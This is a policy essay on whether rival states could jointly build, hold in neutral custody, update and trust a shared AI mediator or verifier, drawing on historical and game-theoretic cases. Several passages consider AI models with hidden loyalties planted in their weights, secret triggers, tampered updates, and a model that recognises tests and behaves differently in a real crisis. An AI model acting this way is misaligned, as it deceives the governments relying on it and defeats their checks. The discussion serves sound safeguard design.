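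Europe has begun to act on the idea. *L'Europe lance EFAI*, a statement the French president's office issued on 2 December 2026, announced the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the initiative's research laboratory has over €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated that Europe would need €30–35 billion over three years to compete, about thirty times that amount.

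Belfield proposes a project led by the United States with its allies and companies, modeled on the F-35 fighter program, whose partner countries share the cost and get different levels of access. The US government would make the main decisions, and agreements with adversaries would come only in the fifth and last phase. The project could still reassure a rival by showing it redacted safety tests, and it would be harder to use for a surprise attack because Washington would have to persuade its allies first. But Beijing would have almost as much reason to distrust an AI mediator built by such a project as one built by the United States alone.

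A few proposals leave room for China. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat, the international satellite organisation set up in the 1960s, as its model. Nine countries would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. China would not be a founder, because the United States would probably refuse, but the founders would encourage it to join later. They would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, imagines a small coalition of companies and countries growing steadily. He concedes that the United States and China have little or no trust in each other, but argues that neither can be ignored.

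Forethought's plan also has safeguards against its most powerful member. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the weights, two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock them, and each founding country's leaders could shut down the data centres. In a project with only two members, the two-thirds rule would require both to agree, so neither could seize the AI, but either could switch it off during a crisis. A neutral host could run the finished system instead.

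Current policy is moving away from shared membership. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) described a draft US letter warning 35 governments that they could not belong to both Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains, and competing initiatives. China had launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. If Washington objects to a third country working with both sides, it is unlikely to start a joint laboratory with Beijing soon.

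Some people who worry about AI safety think a joint AI project would be a mistake. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions that would make AI much safer, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the AI companies, are probably unrealistic. It argues instead for a treaty that bans the most dangerous uses, followed by an agency to verify compliance.

### Instruments have no loyalties

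Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". He argues that CERN, ITER and the space station are mainly scientific and have few military uses, whereas the most advanced AI may be a vital strategic asset. The risk of spying and theft would also be very high. A more important difference is that a shared AI could give one member better advice than another, which even a faulty magnet or particle detector can't do.

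The space station partly answers the military objection. The Soyuz rocket descends from a Soviet ballistic missile, and for nine years American astronauts trusted their lives to it. So rivals can accept deep dependence on each other's technology when both gain from it. But if an engine fails to fire, controllers on both sides find out within minutes. Slanted advice from an AI system causes no such obvious failure, so the state that slanted it would keep all the benefits of cooperation until the other side found out.

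Joint construction therefore looks most promising for a small system with a narrow job, such as counting bombers in satellite images. Both teams could check every training image, and experts could compare the system's counts with their own. The model would not have to be the best available, so slow progress would do less harm, and the engineers would learn little that they could use elsewhere. A jointly built adviser on grand strategy would have none of these advantages, and the two countries would have to keep rebuilding it to keep up with newer models.

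## Custody by a neutral state or an international organization

Regardless of who builds a shared AI, someone must have custody of it afterwards, which means holding the weights and hardware and having the authority to change or stop the system. Neither the United States nor China would want the other to have custody, so the obvious alternatives are a neutral state or an international organization.

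### Six things a custodian could hold

| Part of the system | What its holder could do | Who controls it without a special agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The building | Refuse entry, cut off the electricity or seize the machines | The host state |
| The chips | Withhold replacements or exploit a hidden flaw | The companies that design and make them, and those companies' governments |
| The weights | Copy the model and search the copy for weaknesses | The maker, which keeps the original |
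| The keys | Read encrypted weights and messages | Whoever generated them |
| The right to update | Replace a sound model with a disloyal one | The maker, which trains each new version |
| The right to switch off | Stop the AI just before it reports a violation | The host, and anyone who can cut the power or the network |

An AI system housed in a neutral state can still depend on parts that are not neutral. Suppose Switzerland housed an American model that ran on American chips and downloaded an update from California every month. Swiss guards could keep intruders out, but Beijing would still have to trust the company in California. If Switzerland could refuse updates, Beijing would be safer from later tampering but would still have no protection against any loyalty already trained into the weights when they arrived.

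### Crypto AG and the uses of a neutral reputation

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, sold governments machines for encrypting secret messages. According to Swissinfo, it used Swiss neutrality as a selling point, and more than 100 countries bought its machines. But Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* reports that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, each secretly owned half of the company from 12 June 1970, and that the CIA owned all of it from 30 June 1994. The company exported machines with encryption weak enough for its owners to break.

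Parts of the Swiss state knew who owned Crypto AG. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, found that the foreign intelligence service learned this in autumn 1993. The service collected technical details so that it could read messages from the weak machines too, and later did so with American consent. But the federal police investigated the firm in 1994 and 1995 and gave up without establishing who owned it. No defence minister learned of the operation until 2019.

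A host government's assurance is poor evidence, even when the minister who gives it is honest. Swiss neutrality made Crypto AG more useful to the CIA, because it reassured customers who would never have bought American machines. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees intelligence, warned that foreign services may still want to use Swiss companies as cover. It also warned that Swiss law still lets the country's intelligence service and a foreign partner jointly use such a company to gather information abroad. An agreement to keep a shared AI in Switzerland would have to rule this out.

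Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. Swiss experts could test the devices and influence their design, which customers abroad generally could not. The delegation concluded that Switzerland should buy its encryption only from domestic suppliers, because it has almost no influence over whether foreign suppliers are trustworthy. Washington and Beijing would have at least as much reason to send their own inspectors to a neutral site.

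### SWIFT and the reach of other states' laws

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium and owned by its member banks, carries the messages that banks use to arrange payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained some of these messages by subpoena to trace terrorist funds. It could enforce the subpoenas because SWIFT kept a copy of its data at a centre in the United States. The public learned of the programme from newspapers in 2006.

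Later that year the Belgian data protection commission, and then a joint group of the EU's national data protection authorities, found that SWIFT had broken data protection law by passing the messages to the Treasury. According to Swift's own *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, the Belgian commission concluded in December 2008 that SWIFT complied with Belgian law. SWIFT then reorganised its systems so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe. But the European Commission (2010) proposed an agreement to keep those messages available to the Treasury, and the agreement took effect on 1 August 2010. Its safeguards, listed in Swift's *EU reaches political accord on EU-US Terrorist Finance Tracking Program agreement*, included limiting requests to terrorism and auditing the justification for every search. Moving the data gave Europe a say over American access but did not end it. A backup copy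 of a shared AI in the wrong country could similarly expose both governments' secrets.

Sanctions have also put pressure on SWIFT. In March 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks because new EU rules required it to. It reconnected many of them in 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran. When the United States restored its own sanctions in November 2018, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, although the EU still supported the deal. American officials had warned that SWIFT itself might face sanctions. In March 2022 the EU required it to cut off seven Russian banks.

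A neutral host would have been freer to refuse in 2012 and 2022 than Belgium, which belongs to the EU and NATO. Neutrality would have helped less in 2018, because the United States threatened the organization and its member banks, wherever they were. Custodians of a shared AI would be vulnerable to the same threat if they needed American visas, banks or spare parts.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

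The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for nuclear fuel, at a factory in eastern Kazakhstan. A member state can buy from this bank if its normal supply fails and it cannot buy elsewhere. In 2006, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for the bank if the agency could raise another $100 million (Arms Control Association, 2015). The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010. Representatives of China, Russia and the United States attended the signing of the host agreement in August 2015 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*). The first uranium arrived in October 2019.

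Under the host agreement, which Kazakhstan ratified in *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), the IAEA controls uranium stored in Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the uranium, and no Kazakh court or official may search, seize or expropriate it. Kazakhstan guards the site and is responsible for safety. Kazakh officials and the factory's staff may access the uranium without the agency's permission only for safety inspections, agreed services and emergencies, and the factory must record and report each visit. The agency can fit its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.

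The arrangement has held, but nobody has tested it under strain. No country had asked for the fuel as of August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The bank also depends on Kazakhstan's neighbours. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* describes how the agency needed transit agreements with China and Russia, and how the French part of the stock travelled through Russia by train. Low-enriched uranium is also an ordinary commercial product, so no great power gave up anything precious by letting Kazakhstan store it.

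Finding a custodian has proved much harder for Iran's more valuable stockpile, roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is enough for 10 to 12 nuclear weapons if enriched further. Kazakhstan offered to hold it in June 2026. Marabayeva (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan open to hosting Iran's uranium stockpile if nuclear deal is reached* that President Trump had ruled out Russia and China as custodians. But Rozanskij (2026) argued in *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium* that only those two could guarantee that Iran would get its uranium back if the deal collapsed. The custodians that might have reassured Iran were therefore unacceptable to the United States. By November, Iran's security chief insisted that the country "will not remove a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

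In one way, a model's weights are easier to deposit with a custodian than uranium is, because the maker can hand over a copy and keep the original. They are harder to take back, because inspectors can measure returned uranium to confirm that none is missing but can't tell from returned weights whether somebody has copied them.

### Two keys and a logbook

Custody of a shared AI could follow much of the design of the IAEA's fuel bank. The major difference is that the IAEA has sole control of its uranium, whereas two rival states would probably want the custodian to guard the AI without being able to alter it.

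The United States and China could encrypt the model's weights and split the key between them. Suppose the key is 250, from the numbers 0 to 999. A trusted procedure gives the United States a random number, 417, and gives China 833. Adding the two gives 1,250, and dropping the thousand leaves 250. Either number alone is consistent with every possible key, so neither state can unlock the weights by itself. Real keys have dozens of digits, but the method is the same. The machine that runs the model has to reassemble the key, so its hardware must also be secure.

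The machine would accept new weights, software or standing instructions only if both governments had signed them digitally. The custodian would have no signature of its own, so bribing or threatening its director could not get a change approved. Each approved change would go into a log, along with a digital fingerprint of the new files and of the previous entry. Altering an old entry would invalidate every later fingerprint. Both states would keep copies of the log and of the test results behind each decision.

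Switching the AI off needs a different rule. If either state could do it alone, a state that was breaking a treaty could shut down the system that verifies compliance. Requiring both to agree would mean that a state that had found a serious fault had to let the AI keep running until the other consented. A compromise would let either state pause the system for, say, 48 hours, a few times a year, while cameras and sensors kept recording evidence. The other state would know at once who had asked for the pause. Restarting the last approved version should not need fresh consent, because otherwise either state could keep the AI off after a power cut.

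Inspectors from both states would work at the site permanently, and nobody would enter the machine room without an inspector from each side. Kazakhstan lets IAEA staff in but may accompany them, and the host of an AI could have the same right. Legal immunity would have to cover people as well as machines. Under the fuel bank agreement, agency officials are immune from arrest, but those who are Kazakh citizens have immunity only for their official work. A host government could therefore put more pressure on staff who are its own citizens, so they should not hold the most sensitive posts.

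The fuel bank's donors pledged $150 million at the start to cover its creation and its estimated running costs until 2036, so no donor can threaten it each year with a budget cut. An AI custodian would need a larger fund, because chips wear out and become obsolete faster than steel cylinders. The two rivals could pay equal shares into it in advance and give up the right to withdraw them.

The host agreement for the fuel bank also has rules for ending it. It runs for ten years and renews automatically unless one side gives at least a year's notice. Either side can also leave with a year's notice after a serious breach by the other, and the side at fault pays to move the uranium. Disputes go to three arbitrators. Each side names one, those two choose the third, and the president of the International Court of Justice fills any place left empty for six months. Giving the court's president that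 role might not suit the United States and China, since an American, Joan Donoghue, was president from 2021 to 2024. They could agree on a list of acceptable names beforehand. On exit from an AI agreement, both states' inspectors would watch the custodian destroy the machines that had held the weights, and each state would keep the log.

### Why updates reopen the question of loyalty

A frozen model soon falls behind the AIs that each government uses at home, whereas uranium in a sealed cylinder stays usable for decades. Being outdated matters least for a treaty verifier, which can keep counting launchers as long as they look the same. An adviser loses its purpose once both governments have better ones. A mediator may become unsafe, because newer AIs could study its past proposals, predict its reactions and coach their own delegations on how to steer it.

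Each replacement also brings back the doubts about loyalty. Suppose each new version has a 2% chance of containing a loyalty that the audits miss, independently of the others. After n versions, the chance that at least one was disloyal is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

With two updates a year for ten years, n is 20 and the chance is 33%. With one update every two years, n is 5 and the chance is about 10%. The states would have to weigh this risk against the harm from using an older model.

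Treating different kinds of update differently can reduce the number of risky changes. The model can receive new facts, such as a revised map or last month's satellite images, as documents, with no change to its weights. Engineers from both sides can read a software repair line by line. Only new weights need a complete audit. The custodian could also run the new version beside the old one for several months on the same questions and show both states where the answers differed. This would reveal accidental changes in the model's slant, but the test could miss a loyalty that appears only in response to a secret trigger.

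The rule that both states must approve every update also lets either one exploit delay. A state that had discovered a weakness in the old mediator would want to keep that version, and could find fault with each replacement. To prevent this, every version could have an expiry date. A state that wanted to end the arrangement could then wait for that date, but its rival would at least know that it had stopped cooperating.

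A custodian with a guarded building and a few dozen inspectors also could not train a new version of a leading model, so it would have to get one from a company in one of the two countries or from a joint project. The custodian would control when a new model enters service, but custody would do little to reduce the maker's influence over the model's contents.

### Possible hosts and their supply of chips

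Switzerland has long hosted international organizations and talks between enemies, but the Crypto AG affair would give Beijing an easy argument against it. Singapore trades closely with both the United States and China, but it also lets American warships use its Changi naval base, which could worry China. Kazakhstan hosts the fuel bank and has joined both the American-led Pax Silica and China's rival organization, but Washington has drafted a warning against dual membership, so Kazakhstan may find it hard to stay in both.

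None of these countries makes the most advanced AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. Belfield notes that only one to three companies operate at many steps of the AI supply chain, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A neutral host would therefore have fewer alternative suppliers than the IAEA had when it bought its uranium, and Washington could refuse export licences for replacements. China also has doubts about chips already delivered. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any.

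A custodian could store enough spare chips to last several years, which is realistic for one mediator but not for a large data centre. It could also run the model on both American and Chinese chips and compare the results. A small verifier might run on older chips that several countries can make.

### What Washington and Beijing want from international bodies

An international organization would not depend on one host country's foreign policy, but the US and China disagree about what such organizations should do. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert central control over AI. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) says that the administration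 wants other countries to run American models on American hardware, partly to keep its leverage over powerful AI. A custodian that either rival could veto would reduce that leverage.

China has taken the opposite position in public. Days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China launched it in July 2026. Beijing also supports a central role for the United Nations. But Washington would reject a custodian based in Shanghai, just as Beijing would reject one in California. Werbach expects China's influence within international organizations to grow as the United States withdraws, though the organizations may come to matter less.

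The UN made a modest start in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither has the inspectors, buildings or legal powers that a custodian needs.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would share the benefits of AI and monitor whether countries regulate their most powerful systems. It would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, most of which belong to American allies. Countries that failed its checks could lose access to advanced chips under a separate agreement. An agency whose checks could cut off China's chip supply would be a poor choice to hold an AI that China is supposed to trust. Custody would probably need a separate body whose board gave the two rivals equal votes.

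The IAEA had existed for 62 years when its fuel bank opened, and its inspectors had decades of experience in countries that distrusted one another. A new AI custodian without that experience could begin by holding something neither rival would much mind losing, such as a sealed set of agreed test questions or a small model that counts aircraft in satellite images. That would test the keys, the log and the host's promises before either government entrusted the custodian with secrets.

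## Whether an AI mediator needs more trust than a human one

A shared AI that mediated between rivals would be doing a job that diplomats, churches and governments already do. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites figures showing that third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those between 1990 and 2001. Often at least one side had good reason to doubt the mediator.

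### Algeria and the Holy See

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and by the following spring the two countries had broken off diplomatic relations. Algerian diplomats later carried proposals between the two governments. Algeria also represented Iran's interests in Washington, so the Americans knew it was not their ally. In January 1981 Algeria issued declarations that each government separately accepted. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into a London account held by Algeria's central bank, to be transferred onward once Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran. Washington relied on Algeria to pass on messages accurately and to confirm a fact that would soon be public.

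The Holy See had a harder task in the dispute between Argentina and Chile over three islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. A binding arbitration awarded the islands to Chile in 1977. Argentina rejected the ruling, and the two countries came close to war in December 1978. Pope John Paul II sent Cardinal Antonio Samorè, and both governments agreed to papal mediation. Chile accepted the Pope's 1980 proposal, but Argentina's military government did not. They did not sign a treaty until 1984, after Argentina had returned to elected government. The Pope had no power to enforce a settlement, but his mediation helped resolve a dispute that binding arbitration had not.

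In both cases each government could refuse the terms, which limited how much a disloyal mediator could harm it. The same limit would apply to an AI mediator if either side could reject its proposals.

### Why a mediator that only wants peace may not be believed

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) studied mediators' warnings to one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. He concluded that such a warning is credible only if the mediator leans towards the side it is warning.

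Suppose state A holds 70 of the 100 points at stake in a dispute with state B. A can hold firm at 70 or concede and keep 50. If B is weak, it will accept either. If B is tough, it will fight unless A concedes. A thinks the two are equally likely. War would give A an even chance of winning all 100 points, but A would lose 10 points by fighting, so war is worth 40 points to A on average. Without advice, A holds firm because it expects 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 points, more than the 50 it would keep by conceding. The chance of war is then 50%.

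Suppose a mediator now joins, with intelligence about B that is right 80% of the time. If A could count on an honest report, it would concede when told that B was tough and hold firm when told that B was weak. War would break out only when the mediator wrongly called B weak, and the chance of that is 10%.

But suppose the mediator cares only about peace and counts a war as a loss of 30. When its intelligence indicates that B is weak, an honest report leaves a 20% chance of war, an average loss of 6. If the mediator instead reports that B is tough, A concedes and the loss is zero. The mediator will therefore call B tough whatever the evidence. A knows this, so it ignores the warning and holds firm, and the chance of war is 50% again.

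Suppose instead that the mediator also values each point A holds at β. When its intelligence says that B is weak, honesty is worth

(0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50)β − 6 = 66β − 6

and lying is worth 50β. (The second 50 is A's average winnings in a war.) Honesty pays if β is above 0.375. There is also an upper limit, because a mediator with β above 6 would want A to hold firm even against a rival that was probably tough. A mediator that leaned towards B would have a β below zero, and even more reason to exaggerate B's resolve.

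Kydd illustrates the result with two cases. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig, whose sympathies were with Britain, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In the second case, the mediator was Russia, which was known to favour Serbia. In 1999 its envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin gave Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), a similar warning about a NATO invasion, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. The comparison is suggestive at best, since NATO had already been bombing Serbia for weeks, and Kydd cites a scholar who doubts that Russia still sided with Milošević or that the threat of invasion mattered.

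An honest mediator can also make war more likely. The earlier working paper, Kydd (2002), also titled *Which Side Are You On*, shows that this happens when a state would have conceded without advice. If war were worth only 20 to A in the example, A would concede without advice and there would be no war. An honest report that B was weak would lead A to hold firm, raising the chance of war to 10%.

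### Whether the AI should be neutral

These results suggest that training a shared AI simply to prevent war would be a mistake, because each government would suspect it of exaggerating the other's resolve. Training it to favour whichever government it is talking to wouldn't solve this either, because one mediator can't favour both sides on the same issue.

Whether a neutral mediator can be credible depends largely on what "neutral" means. Kydd calls a mediator unbiased if it doesn't care how the dispute is settled. The political scientist Robert Rauchhaus, using a similar model, calls a mediator neutral if it prefers a settlement that falls between the two sides' positions, and finds that such a mediator can be credible.

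A preference for moderate terms also matters when a mediator vouches for one side to the other. Suppose two states could each withdraw troops from a border, and a mediator gains 10 if both do so and nothing if neither does. Its evidence suggests that the first state will keep its word but that the second has only a 30% chance of doing so. If the mediator doesn't mind one side cheating the other, vouching for the second state is worth 3 on average, while a warning is worth nothing because neither state would then withdraw. Such a mediator would vouch for anyone, so the states have no reason to believe it. If it instead counts cheating as a loss of 10, vouching is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, and it will give the warning. Kydd (2005) found in *The Honest Broker* that in a single round a mediator can build trust only if it would rather see both sides refuse to cooperate than see either exploited.

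The published version, Kydd (2006), assumes that mediators have no intrinsic commitment to honesty, which might not hold for an AI. Developers could train an AI to report what its evidence supports, even when doing so makes peace less likely. The two governments could then give copies of it thousands of invented intelligence files, some showing a weak rival and some a tough one, and check whether its reports followed the evidence, which nobody could have done with Haig. However, a capable model might recognise the test and behave differently in a real crisis.

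In Kydd's model, both sides also know which way the mediator leans. Galtieri could allow for Haig's bias because everyone knew the United States and Britain were allies. A government can't allow for a hidden loyalty in the same way. It may therefore be safer with a mediator whose bias it knows than with an AI that has passed tests for neutrality.

### Whether it needs sources of its own

Kydd assumes the mediator has information of its own. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, studied a mediator that knows only what the two sides tell it. They proved that such a mediator can achieve nothing the two sides couldn't achieve by talking directly, provided that the uncertainty is about a state's resolve or its costs of fighting and that either side can reject a settlement and fight. The result holds whatever the mediator wants and however many private meetings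 it arranges.

In the earlier example, a weak B gets 30 points if A learns the truth and 50 if A believes that B is tough. If the mediator will pass on what B says, B has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to A. If the mediator will keep B's answer secret, B can safely be honest, but A learns nothing.

Fey and Ramsay contrast this with a US mission to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, shared American intelligence and the results of war games, and told both governments that neither would gain from a war. Fey and Ramsay also re-examined data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only passed on information, without sources of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020), a study of peace agreements from 1989 to 2005,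 likewise found that diplomatic knowledge of the two sides mattered significantly.

An AI that has read every public document about a conflict doesn't have independent knowledge in this sense, because both governments can read the same documents with their own AIs. The maker's government could give it secret intelligence, but an American-built mediator that relied on American intelligence would put Beijing in Galtieri's position.

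Fey and Ramsay assume that the mediator can't check what states tell it, but an AI mediator might be able to. No government would let a foreign diplomat read its war plans and budget papers, because the diplomat would remember them. But it might let an AI read them inside sealed hardware that erased everything afterwards. A whole archive is harder to fake than a statement, so the AI could learn something about a state's resolve that the state couldn't credibly tell it. The state would still choose which files to hand over, and it would have to be very confident in the hardware.

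### A mediator that keeps secrets and can walk away

Hörner and colleagues reached a more hopeful result than Fey and Ramsay because they studied a different kind of uncertainty. In their model, each state is unsure how strong the other is, and therefore who would win a war. They found that a mediator that only makes proposals can prevent as many wars as an arbiter whose rulings are binding, if the mediator hides some of what it learns and sometimes ends the talks.

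Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, turned the model into a game. Two players divide 100 points, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. If they fight, only 70 points survive. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and equals get 35 each. Each player privately tells the mediator whether it is strong, and the mediator follows a published programme:

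| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong player with probability 5/8, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, and ends the talks otherwise |

A strong player that knew its opponent was weak would reject an even split, because fighting would bring it 70. But the mediator also proposes an even split when both players are strong. If everyone reports honestly, a strong player that receives this proposal has a 3/7 chance of facing a weak opponent and a 4/7 chance of facing a strong one. Fighting is then worth (3/7) × 70 + (4/7) × 35 = 50, the same as the even split, so the player can accept.

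The threat to end the talks discourages weak players from posing as strong. If both players claim to be strong, they have a 50% chance of fighting, and a weak player who fights a strong one gets nothing. A weak player can expect 43.75 points whether it lies or tells the truth. In theory, the programme prevents a fight seven times out of eight.

Human mediators would find this hard to carry out. Kydd objected that such theories treat the mediator as an "automaton", whereas a real one who wanted peace would not let talks fail while there was still a way to save them. A computer can follow the programme regardless, which is its clearest theoretical advantage over a diplomat. Both governments could approve the rules in advance, including how it makes random choices, and a secure chip could show that it was following them. The rules could be public, as long as the two sides' messages stayed secret.

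The advantage did not produce more peace in the laboratory. Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 12 people each, mostly undergraduates. Players used a computer mediator, untrained human mediators drawn from the other players, or direct messages. With the programme above, weak players admitted their weakness 57% of the time to the computer, 38% to a human mediator and 31% to each other. Yet they avoided conflict in 55% of games with the computer, 50% with human mediators and 57% with direct messages, all far below the theoretical maximum of 87.5%.

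One reason was that honest strong players rejected more than a third of the even splits the computer proposed. Such a player gains nothing by accepting rather than fighting, so even a slight suspicion that others are lying makes fighting the better choice. In a second version of the game, strong players were rarer and the best programme hid nothing about the opponent's strength, but the computer still did no better than direct messages.

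Governments have more time and expertise than students, but they also have more reason to suspect each other. They could also undo an AI mediator's commitment to quit, since their foreign ministers could telephone each other the day after it ended the talks. A state that expected this would have less reason to be honest. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to quitting.

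### What holds a mediator to its word

A human mediator has a career and a reputation to lose. Kydd found that the prospect of future work can keep a somewhat biased mediator honest. For example, a mediator who would gain 10 from a lie with a 50% chance of exposure will be honest as long as their future work is worth more than 20. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies face greater consequences at home for deception, because a free press is more likely to expose it.

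An AI has no career to lose. Its maker does have a reputation, and evidence that one of its models had cheated a government could drive away customers everywhere. But Crypto AG also had a reputation to protect, and it still sold weakened encryption machines for decades because its secret owners valued the intelligence more than the company's good name. It is also clearer who is accountable when the mediator is a person. A government can summon an ambassador to explain, or refuse to work with that person again. When an AI gives bad advice, the maker, the operator and the officials who approved it can blame one another.

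A human mediator's mistakes also affect fewer disputes. If Samorè had misjudged Argentina, the damage would have been limited largely to one dispute. The same AI model might mediate in dozens, and a flaw in it would affect them all. That makes the model a more valuable target for an intelligence service than any single diplomat. Each side could also rehearse against a copy of the AI, which it can't do with a human mediator.

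An AI mediator has the advantage that governments can examine it before they rely on it. They can give it a dispute, then give it the same dispute with the countries' names swapped, and see whether its answer changes. This test doesn't work on a person, who will remember the first version. A human mediator also still knows both sides' secrets after the talks end, and may report to a government with its own interests, as Algeria's diplomats did. An AI's memory of the talks can be erased, if the hardware works as promised, though memory is also useful in a mediation that lasts six years.

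Nobody can bribe an AI with money or blackmail it over an affair, but someone could bribe the engineer who prepares its next update, and the AI would show no sign of guilt. With an AI mediator, states therefore need to trust the people and machines that control it rather than the mediator's character. Inspectors, locks and shared keys can protect against this kind of tampering better than they can protect against a diplomat's private sympathies.

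An AI mediator needs no more trust than a human one to carry messages and propose terms that either side can refuse. But governments have had centuries to learn how to judge envoys and the states behind them, and have little experience of judging an AI's loyalties, so they would need much more evidence to reach the same level of confidence. If the AI also has to hold both sides' secret limits, the two governments must trust its hardware and custodians as well. A human mediator needs much less equipment, though that equipment can leak secrets too.

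### AI in peace mediation today

So far, peace organisations have mostly used AI to help human mediators understand the views of large numbers of people. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes digital dialogues that the United Nations has run in Libya and Yemen. Members of the public answer questions online, and software sorts thousands of responses by topic, language and group, so mediators can learn what people want in places too dangerous for ordinary polling. The CMI – Martti Ahtisaari Peace Foundation, a Finnish mediation organisation, has used AI for similar consultations in Sudan since April 2023.

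Other tools analyse the negotiations themselves. One searches transcripts for issues that the parties haven't openly recognised, and another estimates how far apart their positions are. CSIS built a simulator for a peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine, using the views of 45 experts and data from 375 earlier ceasefire agreements. The UN used an AI model to explore possible solutions to the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, but did not rely on it for definitive answers.

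Forecasting systems could one day give a mediator some independent knowledge, but their estimates are still unstable. Between its May and June updates, ViEWS, a Swedish and Norwegian system that predicts political violence, raised its forecast of deaths in Ukraine for September 2025 from 252 to 465. A mediator quoting the May figure to both governments would have had to correct it a month later.

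Mathen and Sharma describe AI's current role as a partnership in which people interpret the results and make the judgments. In some of these uses, AI's analysis can already influence which issues a mediator raises. But none of them involves two hostile governments confiding their limits to an AI or letting it choose the terms to put before them. The UN's tools also assist a human mediator whom the parties have already accepted, so their use provides little evidence about whether rival states would accept an AI in that mediator's place.

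## How people on opposed sides judge AI mediators

Two rival countries could reject a shared AI even if it had passed every audit, because people judge a mediator's fairness partly by what it says about their own side. Psychologists have measured how much the opposing sides' judgments can differ.

### Why both sides see bias in the same report

In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, shortly after Israeli forces moved into that part of the city. American television covered the question of Israel's responsibility. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 36 minutes of this coverage to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 were neutral or had mixed feelings.

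| Average judgment of the coverage | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the broadcasts favoured the other, a pattern now called the hostile media effect. Vallone and colleagues found two causes. People who are sure their side is right regard a balanced account as unfair, because it gives the other side more credit than they think it deserves. The two groups also disagreed about what the programmes contained, as their counts of favourable references show. If a shared AI found both navies partly to blame for a collision, many Americans and many Chinese could think it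 had put too little of the blame on the other country's navy.

Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side. They were also more emotionally involved, and the study couldn't fully separate the effect of knowledge from that of emotional involvement.

The effect is weaker when people care less. In a telephone survey of 160 voters just before the 1980 US presidential election, 66% thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. When the researchers tested specific articles after the election, they found no general tendency for people to see bias against their own side. A shared AI that earned a good reputation on disputes people care less about, such as fishing quotas, could therefore lose it in its first serious crisis.

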